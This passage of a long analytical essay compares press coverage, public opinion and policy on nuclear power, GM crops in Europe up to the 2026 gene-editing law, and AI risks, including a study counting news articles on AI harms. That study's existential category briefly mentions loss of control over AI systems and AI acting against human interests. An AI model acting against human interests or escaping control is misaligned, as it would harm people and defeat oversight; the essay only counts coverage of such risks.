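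Delay alone made reactors more expensive, because utilities built them with borrowed money. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, paid in equal instalments at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 10%. The debt at the end of construction is about $1.29 billion if the work takes six years and about $1.78 billion if it takes twelve.

Economics and public fear are not entirely separate explanations, though. Rifas lists the grassroots antinuclear movement among several causes, saying that protest won tighter regulation, which made plants more expensive to build and run. According to FAIR, regulators and greater scrutiny after Three Mile Island forced the industry to make costly safety modifications. At Shoreham, the most extreme case, new rules required an evacuation plan, the local and state governments refused to support one, and the finished plant never entered commercial service. But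 it is often hard to tell what caused a cost increase, because the accounts record a cooling system redesign the same way whether the reason was a real defect or a protest.

In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, Robert Cohen (not the physicist Cohen) and Lichter attributed more influence to public fear and the press. In October 1980 they sent questionnaires to 472 people with influence over nuclear policy, and 274 replied. The outside experts were scientists at national laboratories, consultants at nuclear service firms and social scientists who had run energy projects, and 95% of them supported nuclear power. So did about four in five of the respondents from Congress, although only 27% of those approached there replied. All 12 leaders of activist groups wanted to halt development, and two thirds of them also wanted to dismantle existing plants. Yet regulation had moved towards the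 activists' position. Cohen and Lichter inferred that the activists had acquired "a kind of veto power", thanks largely to sympathetic national media.

This is useful evidence about the third link in the news explanation, from the public's ranking to politicians' priorities. It suggests that politicians can tighten the rules on a technology they personally consider safe. But the survey recorded attitudes and did not trace any decisions. It also suggests another cause for the lack of reactor orders, since 93% of the nuclear executives wanted rapid development at a time when their companies were ordering none. A utility with surplus capacity and expensive debt would have stopped ordering even without an antinuclear movement. France, where a state programme had begun in 1974 and the government bore much of the financial risk, kept building reactors despite the same accident and headlines.

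### Germany's long exit

The case that public opposition produced the law is much stronger in Germany. In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in the south-west, and the plant was never built. The movement that grew from such protests helped to found the Green party, which entered the federal parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl, the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power in government, adopted a policy of phasing it out. The two parties took office together in 1998, agreed a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law limited each reactor's total output to the equivalent of about 32 years of operation.

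That law came 16 years after Chernobyl, because the Greens, for whom nuclear power was a founding issue, had entered government. No accident immediately preceded it, so a burst of news coverage cannot explain its timing, though coverage may have helped the Greens to grow in the 1980s.

Fukushima changed German policy quickly. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the accident in March 2011, it suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Later that month the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl. In June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Coverage and public alarm very probably explain the speed, but the new law largely restored the timetable that Merkel's government had abandoned a few months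 earlier. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then delayed the final closures. The American Nuclear Society's *A focus on clean energy transition* reported that Chancellor Olaf Scholz moved the closure of the last three reactors from 31 December 2022 to 15 April 2023.

Judged by deaths per unit of electricity, the usual measure of safety, Germany should have closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The figure is 18.4 for oil, 2.8 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. Air pollution causes most of the deaths from fossil fuels, and the nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and from the evacuation at Fukushima.

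The obvious objection is that Chernobyl's death toll is uncertain, because nobody can identify the cancers caused by low doses among the millions that would have occurred anyway. Our World in Data counts a few hundred deaths, whereas some critics of nuclear power have projected as many as 60,000. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour, about a fortieth of the figure for coal. But on the critics' count, nuclear power would be clearly more dangerous than wind or solar. The averages also omit abandoned towns and contaminated farmland. And they cover only accidents that have happened, so they do little to address the fears of people who, like the League members, worry about a much worse one.

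In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha tried to measure what the German closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data and used it to estimate how other plants would have run between 2011 and 2017 had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution, and judged that the reduction in accident risk could not plausibly be worth that much.

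Those deaths are estimates from pollution models, and they are sensitive to the assumptions. The 2019 working paper had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with some 1,100 additional deaths. Much of the total also depends on the monetary value that economists assign to each life lost. A more fundamental objection is that the model removes the closures but leaves the rest of German energy policy as it was. Supporters of the exit argue that it helped build the political coalition behind wind and solar power. If they are right, Germany would have built fewer wind turbines had it kept its reactors, and the closures cost less than the estimate. The estimate also covers the early closures and is little guide to the last three, which happened in a year when German coal generation fell sharply. Even if all these objections are right, a government that ranked power stations by the deaths they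 cause in a normal year would have shut its coal plants before its reactors.

### Opinion and policy up to 2026

Public opinion has since shifted considerably in favor of nuclear power. By the time the last German reactors closed, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the exit was a mistake, and 34% thought it was right. Gallup found that support for nuclear energy in the United States rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm with links to the industry, reports that 57% of Americans rated the safety of nuclear plants high in 2021 and 19% rated it low.

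Several governments have also become more favorable to nuclear power. The European Union classed some nuclear investments as green in 2022. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. Italy, whose voters rejected nuclear power in referendums after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, is considering it again. In January 2026 TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, is due to reopen under a contract to supply Microsoft. Taiwan, by contrast, shut its last reactor in May 2025. Most people who voted in a referendum that August supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

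Researchers did not expect this. According to a study quoted by Big Think, accidents raise opposition easily, while even long periods of safe operation hardly raise support. Safe operation may have had little to do with the recovery, which coincided with high energy prices, the war in Ukraine and growing concern about the climate. According to Ainsworth (2026), people came to see a catastrophic hazard as a necessary part of cutting carbon emissions. On that reading, many people largely still believed in the danger but had found a reason to accept it. Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication fits this, since its participants still ranked nuclear power second for risk in 2013, though that was only two years after Fukushima.

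The gap in perceived risk has therefore lasted for decades, but its effect on what people want from government has been much less stable. Policy has been slower to recover than opinion, because repealing a nuclear exit law does not bring back reactors that have already been demolished. Support could also fall again. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* warns that the way the Trump administration promotes nuclear energy may turn the public against it. A few weeks after four executive orders on nuclear power in 2025, the president dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without cause, and a staff member working on the overhaul of the commission's rules reportedly told colleagues to assume that it would do whatever they said.

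## Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM crops have caused no disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and nobody has convincingly traced an illness to a GM crop approved as food. Yet European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, and farmers in most of the European Union still grow none. British newspapers were warning readers about "Frankenstein food" at the time. Public fear stirred up by the press is a fairly good explanation of how British supermarkets acted but a poor explanation of EU law, though people often cite the episode as proof that the press can frighten the public and the public can frighten politicians.

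### Food safety, ecology and ownership

A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by adding one from another species. Researchers had produced the first, an antibiotic-resistant tobacco plant, by 1982, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018). Most commercial varieties make their own insecticide, tolerate a herbicide, or do both. Bt maize, which *Genetically Modified Foods* (Raeburn, 2000) describes as one of the first successes of agricultural biotechnology, makes its insecticide using a gene from a soil bacterium. Herbicide-tolerant crops let a farmer spray the whole field, killing the weeds but not the crop.

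The food safety fears are that an added gene might make a plant toxic, cause an allergy or change the plant's chemistry in a way that nobody tests for. The ecological fears are about effects in and around the field. In 1999 the entomologist John Losey and colleagues reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize harmed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Larger field studies two years later found that wild caterpillars rarely met enough pollen from the common varieties to be harmed. British trials of herbicide-tolerant crops, whose main results appeared in 2003, split each of about 60 fields per crop between GM and conventional plants. The GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds, and fewer bees or butterflies, than the conventional halves, because the weedkiller worked so well. The result for maize was the opposite.

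The third objection is to the ownership of seed. Companies patent GM varieties and usually forbid farmers to save seed for the next year, and a few large firms control most of the market. Someone can dislike this arrangement without thinking that GM food is dangerous, and no feeding trial would change their mind. Researchers who only ask whether GM food is a risk to society can't distinguish this person from someone who is afraid of being poisoned.

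### What scientists agreed on

Expert agreement was strongest on food safety. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed a decade of EU-funded research on GM organisms, covering more than 130 projects by over 500 research groups. It concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 after a series of food scares. EFSA assesses each GM variety separately. Its scientists compare the plant's composition with that of a conventional relative, check whether any new protein is toxic or resembles a known allergen, and consider the effects on the environment. They have nearly always found the variety as safe as its conventional counterpart. Critics complain that the company applying for approval supplies most of the data.

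In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. The committee also compared long-term health records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with records from Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. Cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions showed no pattern that GM food would explain. A comparison of whole countries could easily miss a small effect, but it would probably have shown a large one.

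The committee was more cautious about farming. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental damage, but it called the spread of weeds resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate a major agricultural problem. It also thought regulators should judge a new plant by its traits rather than by the method that produced it, and should test plants with new and possibly hazardous traits.

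Some scientists deny that any consensus exists. The ecologist Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* in 2015, a statement that more than 300 people had signed through the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER). They argued that the published evidence was too thin and contradictory to establish either safety or danger. The same year, Erik Millstone, Andy Stirling and Dominic Glover, three researchers in Sussex, made a broader case in *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They objected that supporters of GM crops speak of "risk" as though anyone could assign a probability to every possible outcome, when there is no sound basis for estimating some of them. They also said that companies seem to contradict themselves by calling their plants radically new when they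 want patents and nothing special when regulators ask about safety.

Neither statement includes a claim that GM food is harmful. Millstone, Stirling and Glover say they can imagine GM crops helping to feed people, and they direct much of their criticism at the companies that chose which crops to develop. Their point about patents is weaker than it looks, because an invention can be new enough to patent without being more dangerous than what it replaces. They argue more convincingly that a good record for existing crops does not justify leaving new ones untested, and the National Academies committee largely agreed.

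The 300 signatures are weak evidence of how many scientists share this view, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign. On the evidence, scientists agreed strongly about the safety of eating the approved crops but much less about the effects of growing them, because those effects depend on the crop, the weedkiller and the place. A scientific review cannot settle who should own seed.

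### What Europeans thought

The best record of public opinion is the Eurobarometer, an EU survey that covered biotechnology every two or three years from 1991 to 2005, with about 1,000 respondents in most member states. Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, report that 50% of people in 1991 expected biotechnology to improve their way of life and 11% expected it to make things worse. By 1999 the figures were 41% and 23%. Optimism then recovered, and by 2005 it was slightly above its 1991 level.

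This recovery did not extend to GM food. In 2005 only 27% of Europeans agreed that society should encourage it. The next table shows support among the "decided public" in the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. This group consists of people who gave a view on whether GM food is useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns. In 2005 they were only about half of the sample, so the percentages do not describe whole populations.

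| Country | 1996 | 1999 | Change, 1996–99 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 49 | 19 | −30 | 24 | 12 |
| Luxembourg | 56 | 30 | −26 | 35 | 20 |
| Belgium | 72 | 47 | −25 | 56 | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 47 | −20 | 63 | 48 |
| France | 54 | 35 | −19 | 30 | 29 |
| Ireland | 73 | 56 | −17 | 70 | 55 |
| Portugal | 72 | 55 | −17 | 68 | 65 |
| Italy | 61 | 49 | −12 | 40 | 54 |
| Spain | 80 | 70 | −10 | 74 | 74 |
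| Denmark | 43 | 35 | −8 | 45 | 42 |
| Finland | 77 | 69 | −8 | 70 | 46 |
| Germany | 56 | 49 | −7 | 48 | 30 |
| Netherlands | 78 | 75 | −3 | 65 | 48 |
| Austria | 31 | 30 | −1 | 47 | 25 |
| Sweden | 42 | 41 | −1 | 58 | 32 |

British support fell by 20 points in the three years that included the newspaper campaigns. Support fell further in Greece, Luxembourg and Belgium, and almost as far in France. Campaigns in London can't account for a decline across the continent, though newspapers in those countries may have contributed. British optimism about biotechnology had also started to fall early. Gaskell and colleagues measure it with an index that subtracts the number of pessimists from the number of optimists and divides by the number of people who expressed a view. Britain scored 53 in 1991, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999, so more than half of the fall came before the first cargoes of GM soya had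 caused much argument.

Europeans' attitudes to biotechnology varied with its use. Gaskell reports in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* that in 1999 Europeans were very positive about genetic tests and using biotechnology to make medicines, neutral about GM crops and opposed to GM food. Six years later, 80% of people with an opinion supported gene therapy, including 36% who thought it risky. Support for GM food was 42%, including 17% who thought it risky. The difference apparently depended on the benefits people expected. Given five possible reasons to buy GM food, 56% of respondents said they would do so for better health, 51% for fewer pesticide residues, 44% if the authorities had approved it and 36% for a lower price. The GM crops on the market, however, mostly offered savings to farmers.

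In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) also concluded from the earlier surveys that the absence of benefits explained rejection better than the presence of risks did. If so, a government that spent money explaining how small the risks were was addressing a concern that many shoppers didn't have.

### Europe and America

Gaskell had also compared Europe with the United States, using the 1996 Eurobarometer, a similar American survey and press coverage from 1984 to 1996. According to Mohorčich's summary, coverage of GM food grew more in 12 European newspapers than in the *Washington Post* between 1993 and 1996, and attitudes then worsened more in Europe. But the European articles were not reliably more negative than the American ones. Gaskell took this as support for the idea that more coverage turns people against a technology whatever its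 tone, as Allan Mazur had argued about nuclear power.

The finding is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The comparison is between one American newspaper and a dozen European ones. The extra European articles also appeared just as the first products were reaching Europe, so people would have had something to object to even without the added coverage. Mohorčich doubts that the rule would hold for a technology that got glowing coverage.

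Americans were also less content with GM food than the contrast with Europe suggests. The best-known comparison of expert and public views on GM food is a pair of American surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2015. Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88% said GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The 51-point gap was the widest on any issue Pew covered. The gap on building more nuclear power plants was 20 points, with 65% of the scientists and 45% of the public in favour. The association takes members from every branch of science, so Pew's experts included astronomers and geologists who may never have read a feeding study. Their answers show what scientists in general believed, probably in large part because they trusted colleagues who had studied the question.

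More than half of American adults thought GM food was generally unsafe, while the United States was growing 39% of the world's GM crops by area. Canada is even stronger evidence against the idea that public opinion decides whether a country grows GM crops. Gaskell and colleagues found in 2005 that Canadians held much the same views on GM food as Europeans, yet Canada was one of the world's largest growers.

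### The focus groups

Officials and companies often assumed that opponents of GM crops were ignorant or that newspapers had misled them. The EU paid for a study, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (PABE), to test this assumption. Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain and compared what citizens said with what scientists, regulators and companies believed about the public.

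Times Higher Education's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* (2002) reports that the researchers found no evidence for the officials' claim that resistance came from ignorance and a demand for zero risk. Participants took it for granted that science cannot foresee everything. They wanted to know why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, who had made the decision and who would take responsibility if something went wrong. Most of them knew little molecular biology, but they didn't need it to ask these questions, which drew on everyday experience of people ignoring rules and institutions denying mistakes.

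The 2005 Eurobarometer also suggests that ignorance does not explain opposition to GM food. People who had heard of GM food were no more and no less in favour of it overall than people who hadn't, whereas those who had heard of gene therapy and nanotechnology were clearly more favourable to them. If ignorance were the obstacle, familiarity ought to have raised support for GM food as well.

PABE also listed the idea that newspaper readers are gullible among its myths, but its evidence on this point is weaker. Focus groups can bring out the reasons people give for an opinion, but people may not notice where the opinion came from. The researchers held the discussions around the height of the controversy and had no comparison group from a time or place without media coverage. A participant could distrust the tabloids and still have first heard of GM soya from one of them. Still, participants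 probably did not merely repeat headlines, because many of their questions were about the conduct of regulators, which the headlines often left out.

Some of this scepticism predated the campaigns. Mohorčich quotes a woman in north London who said in 1996, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." Social scientists at Lancaster University were already studying the subject in 1995, according to *The politics of GM food* (ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, 1999).

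### From mad cow disease to empty shelves

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Officials and the beef industry had said for years that BSE was much like scrapie, a sheep disease that everyone assumed was harmless to humans. Millstone, Stirling and Glover report 177 British deaths from the human disease by June 2014. They calculate that removing the infection from cattle and their feed early on would have cost about £20 million, while the failure to do so eventually cost the government more than £20 billion. Although BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, it meant that shoppers first heard official assurances about GM food just after similar assurances about beef had proved false.

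A few weeks earlier, two British supermarket chains had started selling a cheap tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were labelled as GM and sold well. American GM soya, which the EU had approved in April, arrived that autumn. Exporters had mixed it with conventional beans, and soya goes into a large share of processed food, so people who wanted to avoid GM soya mostly couldn't. Greenpeace met some of the cargoes at European ports.

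In January 1997 the European Commission approved a Bt maize even though most member governments had opposed it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize almost at once. News of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February, and in April more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM crops.

The frozen-food chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Five months later the biochemist Árpád Pusztai, of the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed experimental GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. The institute suspended him and soon ended his employment. About 20 scientists publicly supported him in February 1999, and press coverage surged. According to *GM Foods* (Birks 2000), the headlines peaked over ten days that month. The *Daily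 Mail*, the *Express* and the *Independent on Sunday* were all campaigning against GM food. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the potato experiment and judged that flaws in its design and analysis made it worthless as evidence of harm, but by then most of the large supermarkets had promised to follow Iceland.

Supermarkets could do this quickly because of their place in the supply chain. Mohorčich describes how pressure on one business passes up to its suppliers, since each business depends on its customers. A supermarket that fears losing shoppers tells manufacturers to change their recipes, and the manufacturers then tell their suppliers that they will no longer buy GM soya. This doesn't require persuading farmers or passing a law. Supermarkets also had little to lose, because GM ingredients made food only slightly cheaper and customers could not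 taste the difference.

Newspaper coverage was a major reason that supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, although it did not start the change. The supermarket chain Iceland moved first, months before Pusztai spoke and almost a year before the headlines peaked. Its rivals held out through 1998, then followed within weeks of the February 1999 coverage. Nothing else in those weeks seems likely to have moved them all.

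### Why the approvals stopped

The EU's de facto moratorium on GM crops began before the British headlines about GM food. The EU last approved a GM crop for planting in 1998 and left further applications undecided. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Seven other governments signed a milder statement about precaution. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither. British newspapers had campaigned hardest against GM food, but Tony Blair, the prime minister, continued to defend the technology.

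Five governments had enough votes to stop the others from approving a crop. The EU's 15 members shared 87 votes and a decision needed 62, so any group with 26 could block one. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece had five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of 30. The Commission still had the legal power to approve a crop when the governments were deadlocked, as it had done with the Bt maize, but it didn't use that power again until 2004. The maize decision had angered most of the governments, and the whole Commission had resigned over a financial scandal in March 1999.

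Eurobarometer figures suggest that public opinion played some part in which governments joined the five. Among the decided public, average support for GM food fell from 53% in 1996 to 34% in 1999 in the five blocking countries, and from 65% to 54% in the other ten, counting each country equally. The 1999 survey took place in the autumn, after the ministers' declaration, so the sharper fall in the blocking countries may have persuaded their governments to refuse approvals, or the refusals may have persuaded voters that something was wrong with GM crops. Austria and Sweden also had very hostile publics in 1996, but their governments joined only the milder statement.

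Elections also mattered, much as they had for German nuclear power. France had supported the Bt maize in 1996. A year later a left-wing coalition took office with a Green, Dominique Voynet, as environment minister, and by 1999 France was the most important member of the blocking group. Italy also had a Green environment minister. Campaign groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which had been building contacts across borders since the 1980s, gave these ministers arguments and an audience.

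European farmers lost little from the restrictions, so they had less reason to resist them. The main GM crops were soya, maize and cotton, and Europe grew only maize in large amounts. Insect damage to maize was serious mainly in the south. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* notes an American suspicion that precaution could serve as a tool of protectionism, at a time when GM seed was used to produce a growing share of the country's $46 billion in food exports. The pattern of restrictions fits that suspicion only in part. European governments were strict about crops that few of their farmers needed, but they let livestock farmers, many of whom depended on imported soya meal, go on feeding GM varieties to their animals throughout the moratorium.

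Lost trust is the most popular alternative to press coverage as an explanation for resistance to GM crops. The Wilson Quarterly's account attributes much of the resistance to a fall in public confidence in science that had no direct connection with genetics. Nanowerk News' *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010) describes a similar crisis of confidence in the 1990s and links it to BSE, contaminated blood and other failures of regulation. This explanation fits the timing and mostly fits what the focus groups said, but Marris and colleagues' participants treated BSE as a typical example of how regulators behave rather than as the shock that ended their faith in regulators.

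Distrust explains the start of the controversy much better than its persistence. Gaskell and colleagues found that trust in scientists and in the biotechnology industry improved substantially between 1999 and 2005, while support for GM food fell in ten of the 15 countries, including Germany, Finland and the Netherlands. They suggest that years of argument had attached a stigma to GM food that no longer depended on particular fears. They also wonder whether the moratorium made things worse, since people could reasonably ask why it existed if there was no problem.

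The press could have contributed to all of this by giving BSE, Dolly and the protests a large audience, and European coverage grew early enough, up to 1996, to have had this effect. But the moratorium also depended on five particular governments, a voting rule that gave them a veto and a Commission that had lost its nerve, none of which the *Daily Mail* brought about.

### The laws that followed

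The EU replaced its old rules in stages. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a February 2001 vote in the European Parliament as clearing the way to end the moratorium. The resulting directive on releasing GM organisms into the environment required a risk assessment for each crop and monitoring after approval, and limited consents to ten years. The blocking governments still held out for labels, which were introduced by two regulations in 2003. Food must carry a GM label if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from approved GM material, and businesses must be able to trace that material from the seed to the shop. The Commission ended the moratorium in May 2004 by approving a GM sweetcorn for import.

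Governments had demanded labels on GM products so that people could choose, but supermarkets did not want to stock labelled products, so shoppers rarely saw them. The new rules did not reassure people. Between 2002 and 2005, support among people with an opinion fell across Europe except in Italy, where it rose, and Spain, where it held steady.

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that resentment of the ruling might help explain the low support in 2005, but the interviews took place before the panel's findings came out in early 2006. Europeans may have resented the complaint itself.

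The exporters gained little from winning the case. The EU approved many more GM crops for import, mostly as animal feed, but hardly any for planting. It approved a starch potato called Amflora in 2010, but an EU court annulled the approval three years later, after the potato had left the market. One Bt maize remained, and Spain grew most of it, on about 100,000 hectares. According to the campaign group GMWatch's *Eurobarometer*, support fell even in Spain, by about a fifth in the five years to 2010, and strong support across Europe was down to 5%.

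In 2015 the EU gave up trying to make its members agree about growing GM crops. A new directive let a government ban an approved crop for reasons such as farm policy, land use or social and economic effects, as long as these did not contradict EFSA's safety assessment. Within months, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out, along with Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the French-speaking part of Belgium. Ministers who had spent years looking for scientific grounds for a ban could now give their other reasons openly, while EFSA's scientists continued to assess safety, the one question they could answer.

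### Gene editing and the law of 2026

By then scientists could also change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species. The EU calls such methods new genomic techniques. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM laws covered plants made with new methods of inducing mutations, according to the European Commission's history of the legislation. A gene-edited wheat therefore needed the same long assessment as a soya bean with a bacterial gene, although breeders could legally get some of the same mutations with radiation or chemicals.

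In 2023 the Commission proposed looser rules for plants made with new genetic techniques, and the Parliament and the member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The British farming ministry's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Defra, 2026) describes two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. They need only a simpler check of their status, although organic farmers still may not use them. Category 2 covers all other plants made with these techniques, which remain under the GM rules with some changes. England adopted a similar system for "precision bred" plants in 2025.

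The law's reasoning is close to what the National Academies committee recommended in 2016, with one large exception. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that the law judges plants by their genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them, but that Parliament insisted on keeping herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants out of category 1. These plants stay under the GM rules even if their genetic change is tiny and could have occurred in nature. Breeders have sold conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops for decades without GM approval, so food safety cannot be the reason. The exclusion makes more sense as a response to the ecological argument about weedkillers, and it also covers the two traits at the centre of the 1990s controversy. The law also addresses the dispute over ownership. European Parliament's *New genomic techniques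 for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) confirms that companies can patent the new plants, subject to safeguards meant to keep them affordable and accessible to farmers.

Farm organisations supported the law this time. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* quotes Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, calling it a "landmark decision". The plants in development include pathogen-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize, which are far more useful to European farmers than GM cotton or soya were.

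The governments approved the law by a narrow margin on 21 April (ERA Portal Austria, *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems*, 2026). Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). A law now needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. These nine countries have just under 34% of the population, and one more country the size of the Czech Republic would have stopped the law. Germany's abstention brought the opponents close to a veto, but France and Italy, which had supplied 20 of the 30 blocking votes in 1999, did not join them.

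Public anxiety was much lower by 2025, or at least less focused on genetic modification. Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) found that 6% of people mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when asked to say in their own words what worried them about food. When asked to pick their main concerns from the topics they had heard of, 39% chose pesticide residues, a quarter chose GM ingredients and 9% chose new biotechnology such as genome editing.

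The last figure is low partly because only 37% had heard of genome editing in food, and people could not pick a topic they hadn't heard of. Roughly a quarter of those who had heard of it were worried, compared with about four in ten for GM ingredients, which 59% had heard of. Gene editing seems to alarm people less than the older GM food, but most Europeans had no view of it when their governments changed the law. They could form one once the products arrive, as they did after 1996, especially as many of the products will have no GM label.

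Opponents have challenged the law in court. The campaign group SAFE (2026) supports a case that Slovakia announced on 2 September and says the law weakens consumer protection by removing labelling and traceability safeguards for category 1 plants. Slovakia argues that the court already decided in 2018 that such plants are GM organisms. This argument may fail, because the 2018 ruling interpreted the directive of 2001, and EU legislators can change a directive. Slovakia would have to show that the new law violates something legislators can't change by an ordinary vote, such as the consumer protection or precaution required by the EU treaties. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that a German organic breeding association and others have brought a separate case.

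Scientists also still disagree. When the Slovak Academy of Sciences endorsed the law, ENSSER's *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation* (2026) accused it of ignoring the evidence and said the debate was far from over. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and until then every gene-edited crop in the EU needs the same approval as the GM soya that arrived in 1996.

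## AI harms in the news compared with experts' rankings

Critics accused the press of exaggerating the dangers of reactors and GM crops. Critics of AI coverage disagree with each other. Some argue that the press neglects existential risk in favour of fraud, bias and job losses, while others complain of a "technopanic" in which talk of extinction dominates. Article counts largely settle which description is accurate, at least for 2022 to 2024. It is harder to judge whether the press had the wrong priorities, because AI experts' rankings of the risks differ considerably depending on who is surveyed and what they are asked.

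### What the news reported

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos gathered English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 42,853 articles they could retrieve in full, 16,312 described at least one harm or risk.

Of those 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, mainly economic harms, such as lost jobs, and the use of AI to deceive people, especially in politics. Legal and rights-related risks, chiefly privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and content safety risks, such as sexual deepfakes, in 8.29%. Existential risks came fifth at 7.24% and environmental risks last at 1.86%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks.

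The existential category included human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that acts against human interests. About 1,180 articles mentioned such a risk, less than 3% of all the AI articles retrieved.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a technopanic, since seven times as many articles mentioned a societal risk as an existential one. The complaint may still be fair for particular weeks, such as those after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An average over 34 months would hide such a peak. The count also treats a passing mention the same as a front-page story, and readers may remember one headline about the end of humanity better than seven about jobs.

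The researchers started from a list of AI risks that other scholars had compiled from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Existential risk did not appear at any level of that list, so the researchers added it. Newspapers therefore gave some coverage to a danger that the policies, at least as those scholars sorted them, had left out. This fits poorly with the news explanation, which depends on governments having taken their priorities from the press.

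### How far to trust the counts

The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, for most of the reading. It identified which articles described an effect of AI, summarised every negative effect it found, and assigned each of the resulting 47,731 summaries to a category.

To check the last step, two of the researchers categorised 1,060 summaries by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. The model did much worse, with an average F1 score of 0.60. F1, which also has a maximum of 1, combines precision (the share of items the model put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging in a category that the model put there). Many of the mismatches were defensible, since a story about a deepfaked politician could fit more than one category. But the researchers judged that the model had put 14.6% of the summaries in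 a plainly wrong category.

The study reported only the six of 12 categories in which the model's recall was at least 0.70. Existential risk ranked fifth of those six. The study can't establish how existential risk compares with the dropped categories, which include concentrated power and AI systems that malfunction.

The recall threshold does limit how far the existential figure could be too low. Suppose the model was right about every article it labelled existential but missed 30% of those that deserved the label. The true share would be

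7.24 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 10.3%

Wrong labels push the estimate the other way. If only 65% of the labels were correct, the true share would be

7.24 × 0.65 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 6.7%

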